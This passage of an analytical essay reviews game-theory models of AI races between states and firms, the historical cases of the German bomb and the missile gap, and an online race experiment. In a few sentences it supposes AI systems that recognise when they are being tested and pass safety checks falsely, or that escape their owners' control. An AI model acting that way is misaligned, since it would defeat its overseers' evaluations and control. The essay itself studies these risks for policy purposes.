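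Publishing is a separate decision, which the 2023 paper does not model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software.

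In Ding's model, laboratories with the most progress to protect stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but each warning can become more likely to make the rival speed up. In one numerical example, raising the gain from reporting by a fifth increases the share of dangerous findings that laboratories report from 24% to 29%, and the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up from 50% to 60%. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience can make public warnings speed up the rival less often. If a laboratory's only reason to report is to prevent a shared accident, its warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident. The model is about companies, but a government deciding whether to publish its test results would face a similar choice.

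Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that public information is true, so they leave out deliberate deception, but their equations can be used to estimate who would gain from it. Suppose the lead is 0.3, with *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, and the runner-up convinces the leader that it is 0.6. The leader raises its safety to 0.70, and the runner-up's chance of winning rises from 38% to about 50%. The risk of disaster falls from 55% to about 45%, since both states take more care. Pretending to be stronger would backfire, because the leader would cut its safety and become harder to beat. In reality a state might exaggerate its strength to persuade a rival to give up, but in this model neither state can leave the race. Since both states would gain by looking weak, neither has much reason to believe the other when it claims to be weak.

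The model also leaves out learning about a rival's safety rather than its capability. Each state chooses its safety level without seeing the other's choice. Suppose two equally capable states, with *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, would each choose a safety level of 0.4. If one learned for certain that its rival had committed to total safety, its best choice would rise to about 0.79, because the rival would be slower and easier to beat. If it learned that the rival was taking no precautions, its best choice would fall to 0.26. The paper similarly finds that when states differ in how much they fear a disaster, the more cautious state takes fewer precautions against a reckless rival than against another cautious one.

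So a government that tests its systems carefully has a reason to let its rival confirm this, ideally through the rival's own inspectors. The confirmation would have to come before the rival chose its own level of safety, and the government's commitment to testing would have to be hard to reverse. Otherwise the rival would have reason to worry that the tests would stop once the inspectors left.

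## What states did with intelligence about rival weapons

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model either know a rival's capability or know how unsure they are about it, but American officials in two weapons races acted on beliefs about a rival that turned out to be wrong. During the Second World War they feared a German atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s they feared a large Soviet lead in missiles. They sped up their own programmes while afraid, and did not clearly slow down when better intelligence arrived.

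### The German bomb

Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, uses wartime memos to trace the rise and fall of Allied fears of a German atomic bomb, which peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the University of Chicago's atomic laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own did. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work, which moved from research to production at about this time.

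The Germans, by contrast, never went beyond research, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. By the end of 1942 they had judged that a bomb would take an immense effort, which they could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

The United States accelerated its bomb program partly out of fear of a rival's bomb and partly because it learned that a bomb was feasible. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast when its bombs would be ready. A government that learns a bomb is feasible has a reason to build one whatever its rivals are doing, and it also finds a rival's bomb more believable.

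By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It had found the project's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, too easy to keep track of, and had seen no sign of the industrial plant a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" until someone had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material.

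Groves also had the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had done. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the team that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He later called this evidence irrefutable, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less sure, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and materials in spring 1945.

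The American work continued. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was referring to the race in the past tense, to justify what the project had already done. The likely target had become Japan, so the decision to continue no longer depended on the news about Germany.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left. He later wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", though Wellerstein notes that he may have had other reasons. Albert Einstein, whose early warnings helped start the American effort, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this statement as a letter to President Roosevelt, but they cite a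 *Newsweek* article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death. The truth about Germany mattered greatly to both men, but neither had the authority to slow the project.

### Would the test ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project also faced a safety question much like the one in the race models. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that he privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The physicists could not safely check for this danger with a full-scale explosion, so they had to rely on calculation. They found the disaster improbable, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test, in July 1945.

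Emery-Xu and colleagues say that uncertainty about Germany was part of the reason the government put development ahead of safety. That may be true of the earlier years, but it cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test, because Germany had surrendered two months before. By then, a delay would have meant a longer war with Japan. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight. So a project that takes safety risks because of a rival may keep taking them after the rival is no longer competing.

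The physicists did make the check, however, and got the right answer. The race may have left them without the extra time that Teller wanted.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

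*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection of declassified studies, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan of where the number 500 came from. The agencies had earlier predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers. Then CIA economists studied the tail numbers on photographed aircraft and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast and, according to Kaplan, Air Force analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

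Soviet boasting helped the new forecast along. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The forecasts of Soviet launchers then changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Majority or CIA, for 1961 | Air Force, for 1961 | Majority or CIA, for mid-1963 | Air Force, for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
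| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

In February 1960, the Air Force's forecast of Soviet missiles for 1961 was within the majority's range. The Air Force usually gets the blame for the missile gap, and it had a motive to exaggerate, since a large Soviet force would justify a large American one. But the Army and Navy, which would have lost money to the Air Force, also forecast too many missiles, though their figures were the lowest.

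Like Groves, the analysts had to show that something did not exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. But the Air Force could reply that spy planes had not photographed most of the Soviet Union. The answer came from reconnaissance satellites and from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel. In August 1960 the first of the satellites brought back more usable coverage than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. Penkovskiy told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets were waiting for a better one.

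The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), a published version of the September document, contains a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The figure of 4 is correct but comes from later analysis. In 1961, officials knew the United States was ahead but still thought the Soviet number might be several times higher.

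### What the missile gap changed

The alarm after Sputnik sped up US weapons programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* records that in November 1956, before Sputnik, the Air Force had approved a plan that cut four squadrons of Atlas missiles and lengthened the schedule. After Sputnik, according to Bird and Bird, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

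Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American response a "risky development strategy", but their evidence is the number of missiles, which does not show whether engineers became less careful in testing each one. The alarm did lead to more checking of claims about the rival. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, responded to hostile questioning in the Senate in January 1960 by ordering a review of the evidence and approving a task force of about 30 analysts. Their work did not cover the safety of American weapons.

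The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap had disappeared. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. An October 1963 intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, forecast that the Soviet Union would have only 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1965. Fear of being behind therefore cannot explain the later American missiles.

There are other explanations. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, had a study calculating that 200 submarine-launched missiles would permanently deter a Soviet attack. Advisers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, persuaded him that the country also needed bombers and land-based missiles that could hit military targets, according to Shapley's McNamara biography, *Promise and Power*. Targeting the enemy's forces requires more weapons as those forces grow, and Air & Space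 Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force could use this strategy to justify bigger budgets.

The good news in the September 1961 estimate may still have had some effect. Bird and Bird say the estimate gave the government a new basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. The government might have bought even more without it.

### Do the cases support the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate how much risk the state that is behind will take:

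| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low | ICBM race: high |
| Public information | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

The table fits the model neatly, but they chose the cases to illustrate it, and each fits less well on a closer look.

The United States was ahead in the ICBM race, though it supposedly took risks because it was behind. In the model's private case, states are unsure about a rival but not badly misinformed. The model also leaves out bluffing, which played a large part in the race. Khrushchev hoped his boasts would make the United States give way, but they helped cause the American build-up.

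The space race is hard to separate from the ICBM race. Americans learned from Sputnik's launch that they were narrowly behind in satellites, and they launched their own four months later. The launch also convinced many of them that they were far behind in missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis mainly to the impression made by Soviet missile and space successes. The CIA had its own forecasts to defend, but this explanation is fair. Much of the evidence for two of the four cells therefore comes from a single rocket. A failed satellite launch, such as the American one in December 1957, is also nothing like the shared disaster in the model.

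South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far the programme had got. But in their model, states always know that they are racing. It is also hard to see why the gap between South Africa and its rivals counts as small, since the rivals they name are the United States and the Soviet Union.

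In the treaty case, most countries without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind and do not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two other reasons they do not try: the treaty gives them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and building a bomb would risk retaliation.

### Alarm and reassurance

If alarming intelligence speeds programmes up and reassuring intelligence does not slow them down, even accurate intelligence will tend to speed up a race over time. The American decisions of 1944 and 1961 fit this pattern, but in other decisions from the same two races, reassuring beliefs accompanied slower work. Germany gave the bomb a low priority in 1942 partly because its officials wrongly thought that nobody else would succeed. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority while his government underestimated the Soviet one.

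Timing may explain the difference. The German and American officials who held back had not yet committed themselves to a large programme. By November 1944 the Manhattan Project was eight months from its first test, and by September 1961 the missile programmes had contractors, budgets and a new strategy behind them. Reassurance may have much more effect before a programme grows large than after. This is a guess from a handful of cases, in which cost, war and domestic politics also changed.

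Officials who ignore a reassuring intelligence report may be protecting a budget, but they may also have good reason to distrust it, because earlier reassuring reports have been wrong. The historian Houghton notes that American intelligence was right about Germany but expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. Wohlstetter (1974), whose own warnings about Soviet attack had helped shape the debate of the 1950s, argued that after the missile gap American forecasts tended to underestimate the future size of Soviet offensive forces.

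### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Missile launchers are large and stay in one place, yet the forecast of November 1957 took nearly four years to correct. The fear of a German bomb took more than two years to correct after it peaked. AI leads may be much shorter than that. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. If corrections took as long as the earlier ones, a government would learn the truth about its lead only after the lead had gone. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show how capable the model inside it is. However, companies sell or publish many of their models, and a rival's analysts can test those directly.

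Ferguson compares America's present position with its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He thinks China should want to discuss limits on AI now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was once in the same position, but it chose to build weapons and would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up.

The danger was also different. More missiles made a war more destructive, but a missile does not pursue aims of its own. Teller's question is the closest parallel, since an accident would have harmed every country, whoever caused it. But it was a question about physics, and the air would behave the same whether or not anyone was testing it. Developers have to check each new AI system afresh, and some systems can tell when they are being tested.

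## Models in which pausing can serve a state's own interest

In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states decide how careful to be but cannot decline to race. Other models let them hold back. Some of these suggest that two selfish governments could both pause, while others suggest that they would race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. The results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about the rival.

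### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the AI race between states is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In the usual argument for racing, the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state wins by racing, and if the rival races, a state that holds back loses. Both states would be better off if neither raced, but neither gains by holding back.

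*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, presents a model that contains both games. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, whether to keep a normal pace or to accelerate and neglect risk. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from a possible disaster.

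Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 25% and a disaster would cost each country 20. If accelerating carries a 5% chance of disaster, *c* is 1. The expected payoffs, with the row country's first, are:

| 5% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating earns 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 against one that accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6. If the chance of disaster is 20%, *c* rises to 4:

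| 20% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Accelerate** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because a payoff of 6 is better than 4. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because 2 is better than 0. The game becomes this kind of trust dilemma when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a country gains by accelerating alone. In this example that amount is 2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of disaster.

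Neither country needs to trust the other completely to hold back. In the second table, compared with accelerating, holding back gains a country 2 if the rival also holds back and loses it 2 if the rival accelerates, so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If the chance of disaster were 40%, that threshold would fall to 25%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms and conclude that treaty verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

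But mutual acceleration remains stable no matter how large *c* becomes. Both countries bear the full cost if either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that runs over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each. Countries earn something from their AI in the meantime, and if careful work earns more than fast work, restraint can last even when *c* is low. Using the values in the first table, and assuming each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, careful work has to earn about 0.11 more per round than fast work to sustain restraint if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

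### Is the race dangerous enough?

People who want to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The winner might also lose much of what it was racing to protect, because a system that could defeat a great power could also defeat its owner if people lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn their own country's democracy.

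This is a serious argument because the possibility of these outcomes lowers the payoff from racing alone, which determines which game the states are in. But the paper too quickly treats any non-negligible chance of these outcomes as enough. In the first table, a 5% chance of disaster, which is hardly negligible, still leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, gives a simpler condition. The race becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if *W* and *D* are equal.

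This condition does not include the harm from losing. In the post's model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back, so a state that trusts its rival to do so need not fear losing. In the RAND model, one country always builds AGI, and a country that holds back may still come second. A government that expects a pause to end with someone winning is therefore closer to the RAND model, and will agree to wait only if the chance of disaster is higher.

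### How bad a disaster has to be before both states pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two states would both pause work on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower, but its system is completely safe. There are three outcomes for each state:

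- A safe win is worth 1.
- A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
- A disaster costs both states *C*, which can be larger than 1.

Luck plays a part in who wins. The model uses the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but with a measure of luck, *σ*, in place of decisiveness. A *σ* of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

If two evenly matched states both pause, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That payoff is below 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6, so neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause.

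Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12%, because the careless rival usually wins. It serves the state's interest only if *C* is above about 8.9.

The paper's formulas also cover unequal states. With the same *W* and *σ*, they give these values of *C* for each stable outcome:

| Lead | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
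|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the leader pauses "Subversion". With a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger unless *C* is above 3.6. The leader can still pause, because it wins 62% of the time even then. When the states are level, both may pause at a much lower *C*, but they have to trust each other if *C* is below 8.9.

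A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, level states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches about 0.8. More luck has a similar effect, and doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for level states from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 2.2. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in the formula, so *σ* measures how much chance decides the winner.

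"Moratorium" is also too strong a word for what the model describes. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and takes the whole advantage. This is closer to an agreement to build slowly and check everything than to an agreement not to build. The model also assumes that enough care removes all the danger.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results with the government. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

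### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model by David Tan, leads to a much bleaker conclusion: making the disaster worse does nothing to slow the race. Two states compete to deploy AGI. It costs *I* to deploy, is worth *V* to the state that deploys first, and is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

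Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states race even though they expect to lose by it.

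If *I* is 1, *π* is 50% and *D* is 10, the suicide region runs from *V* = 2 to *V* = 12. At *V* = 8, a state expects a payoff of −2 if it leads and −5 if it follows, so each state tries to lead. If *D* rises to 100, the upper limit rises to 102 and the lower limit stays at 2.

The follower's payoff applies only if the other state deploys. If neither deploys, neither faces a disaster and both get 0. At *V* = 8, a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, because 0 is better than the −2 it would get by deploying. So the suicide region becomes a trust dilemma once both states can wait. Tan accepts that the RAND model can describe the choice before a race begins. His own model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate.

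A state has good reason to expect that of its rival if the prize is growing. Suppose both states know that *V* will soon pass 12, when deploying is the better choice even against a rival that would have waited. Each then expects both to rush to deploy at that point, with an even chance of getting 0 as leader or −5 as follower, an average of −2.5. Deploying a little earlier, as soon as *V* passes 7, is better. But the rival can reason the same way and deploy earlier still, which moves the point at which both states deploy back towards *V* = 2. A pause can avoid this if safety improves fast enough that deploying never becomes tempting while it is still dangerous, or if the states can stop each other from deploying.

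The disaster term also no longer cancels out if the two systems are not equally safe. If a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, then with *D* = 10 it should deploy no matter how small the prize is. Tan calls this extra incentive to deploy a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the governments most worried about a disaster may race hardest if they also distrust their rival's safety work.

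For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. In the models of RAND and of Roussel and colleagues, an accident that raised both states' estimates of the danger could make a pause possible. In Tan's model, it would either change nothing or lead a state that trusted its own system more than its rival's to deploy sooner. He would prefer to change the payoffs. In the example with *D* = 10, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would remove the suicide region. Another remedy is to require the leader to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification, but no authority could collect such a deposit from the United States or China.

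In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find similar behaviour in a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

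But these firms are less trapped than Tan's states. If one can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down in response. States might respond the same way, but they would find it harder to make a credible commitment than firms, which can bind themselves by contract or accept regulation. The result about market size is even harder to apply to states, because no policy could merge two rival powers, whereas a regulator can limit the number of firms.

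### Whether holding back alone makes anyone safer

The models also differ over what a state achieves by pausing while its rival races. It achieves nothing in the RAND model, because one careless country is enough to cause the full harm, or in Tan's basic model, because the rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous. A lone pause reduces the risk only in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the careful state sometimes wins. In that model, pausing can therefore be the best choice even against a racing rival if the disaster would be bad enough.

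Roussel and colleagues' assumption is reasonable if the careful state has a real chance of finishing first and its system could then prevent others from causing a disaster. It is less reasonable if the loser can still deploy a dangerous system later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the race in their model ends when one state builds superintelligence, and that in reality a loser might carry on.

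### Hostile laggards and safer technology

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds learning over time. States gain technical knowledge as they wait, and can deploy either the most powerful version of the technology they know how to build or a weaker one they understand better. In this model, even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In this model, a state that is behind is dangerous because it has no well-understood version of the technology to fall back on. In one example, its attempt to deploy carries an 11% risk of disaster, but once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally capable with a 1% risk. This is why the race can become safer when a bitter rival catches up. Until then, the rival takes the larger risk only if enmity multiplied by the performance of its weaker technology is high enough. Slowing a bitter rival's progress,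 for example by restricting its access to computer chips, could therefore make it more reckless, unless it falls so far behind that taking the risk is pointless.

Safer technology can also increase the danger. With enmity at 0.3, another of the paper's examples gives these results:

- If the most powerful version has a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state deploys it.
- Between about 17% and 20%, both deploy it only if they are level.
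- Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race.

Safety work that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, an effect economists call risk compensation. Once the risk is below 17%, further cuts make the race safer, because the states are already taking the gamble. When enmity is higher, states gamble sooner, so safety work is more likely to help. A partial fix is worth less if the government responds by using a more powerful system, but that is not a reason to leave faults unfixed.

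### What a check changes

None of these models includes a test of an AI system, so any conclusion about checking is an inference from them. In the models, states act on their estimate of the risk, and a check can change that estimate. Roussel and colleagues come closest to this point when they note that states decide based on how harmful they think losing control would be, not how harmful it would actually be.

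In the RAND example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster passes 10%. Suppose officials think the chance is either 4% or 20%, with 4% three times as likely. Without a test, they can't tell which is true and must rely on their average estimate of 8%, so their country accelerates. A test that revealed the truth would have a one in four chance of showing that the figure was 20%, in which case both countries could do better by holding back.

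The rival has to learn the result too. If only one country finds out that the chance is 20%, the other still believes it is 8% and accelerates. The first country then does better by accelerating too, which gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the risk. But a country that wanted its rival to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the rival might believe the result only after its own experts had checked it.

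A test could sometimes change a state's decision without any agreement between states. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, with equally bad results, so it builds. If a test raised its estimate of the chance of losing control above 20%, it should stop. In Tan's example, a state that learned that its own system had only a 40% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for its rival's, should wait until the prize passed 5 instead of 2.

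A reassuring test result can have the opposite effect. Suppose both countries in the RAND example believe the chance of disaster is 12% and hold back, for a payoff of 6 each. If a test then indicates that the chance is only 4%, they face a prisoner's dilemma again, and both accelerate for an expected payoff of 5.2 each. But if the system passed only because it recognised the test, and the chance was still 12%, accelerating would give each country only 3.6.

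## An experiment on falling behind

The models in the previous sections assume that governments work out which choice serves them best. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave real people a similar choice in an online game. Players were more likely to take a risk after their opponent had taken one. The evidence that falling behind made them take more risks is weaker than the title suggests.

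### The game

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them. Each player took the role of a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then won 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize.

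At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% cap faced a 30% risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback. Throughout the race, players could see their opponent's last choice and both players' progress.

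The cap determined what kind of game the players were in. If each player made the same choice in every round of a race of average length, these would be the expected earnings, in units:

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe opponent | Safe against an Unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

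Under the 10% cap, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it than if neither does. Under the higher caps, the game looks like the trust dilemma in the RAND model, where each side should be careful if it expects the other to be.

But players could change their choice each round, and a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that choice would add only a 10% risk of a setback and raise expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Careful pairs therefore faced the same temptation as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

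### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps. In a separate task, players chose among options ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and those choices did not predict how they played in the race.

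The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that many players opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference between this group and the 60% group. The comparison is weak because the groups played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, the cap has no significant effect.

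The better-known results come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after these predictions had failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. The log-odds coefficient is 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the regression includes the player's first choice.

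Some of this may not be a response to the opponent. A player who always chooses Unsafe may provoke the opponent into doing the same, and the player's next Unsafe choice then looks like retaliation. The type of regression the researchers preregistered gives each pair its own baseline, which removes some of this effect but may also remove some real retaliation. Its coefficient is only 0.28, so the odds are about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

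The results on race position depend much more on how the regression is set up. The simpler versions assume that position has the same effect whatever the players did last. In those versions, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The fuller versions let the effect vary with the players' last choices. If both had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), or by about a fifth if the regression leaves out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.11). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step ahead raised the odds by about a fifth. The claim that falling behind leads to unsafe choices therefore fits only some situations in the game.

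Even where the pattern fits, players may have chosen Unsafe for a reason other than fear. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect an extra 1.4 units each time at no risk. Losing could even pay better than winning. Suppose that, under the 90% cap, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that. After nine rounds, the second player loses but keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

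### What the experiment adds to the models

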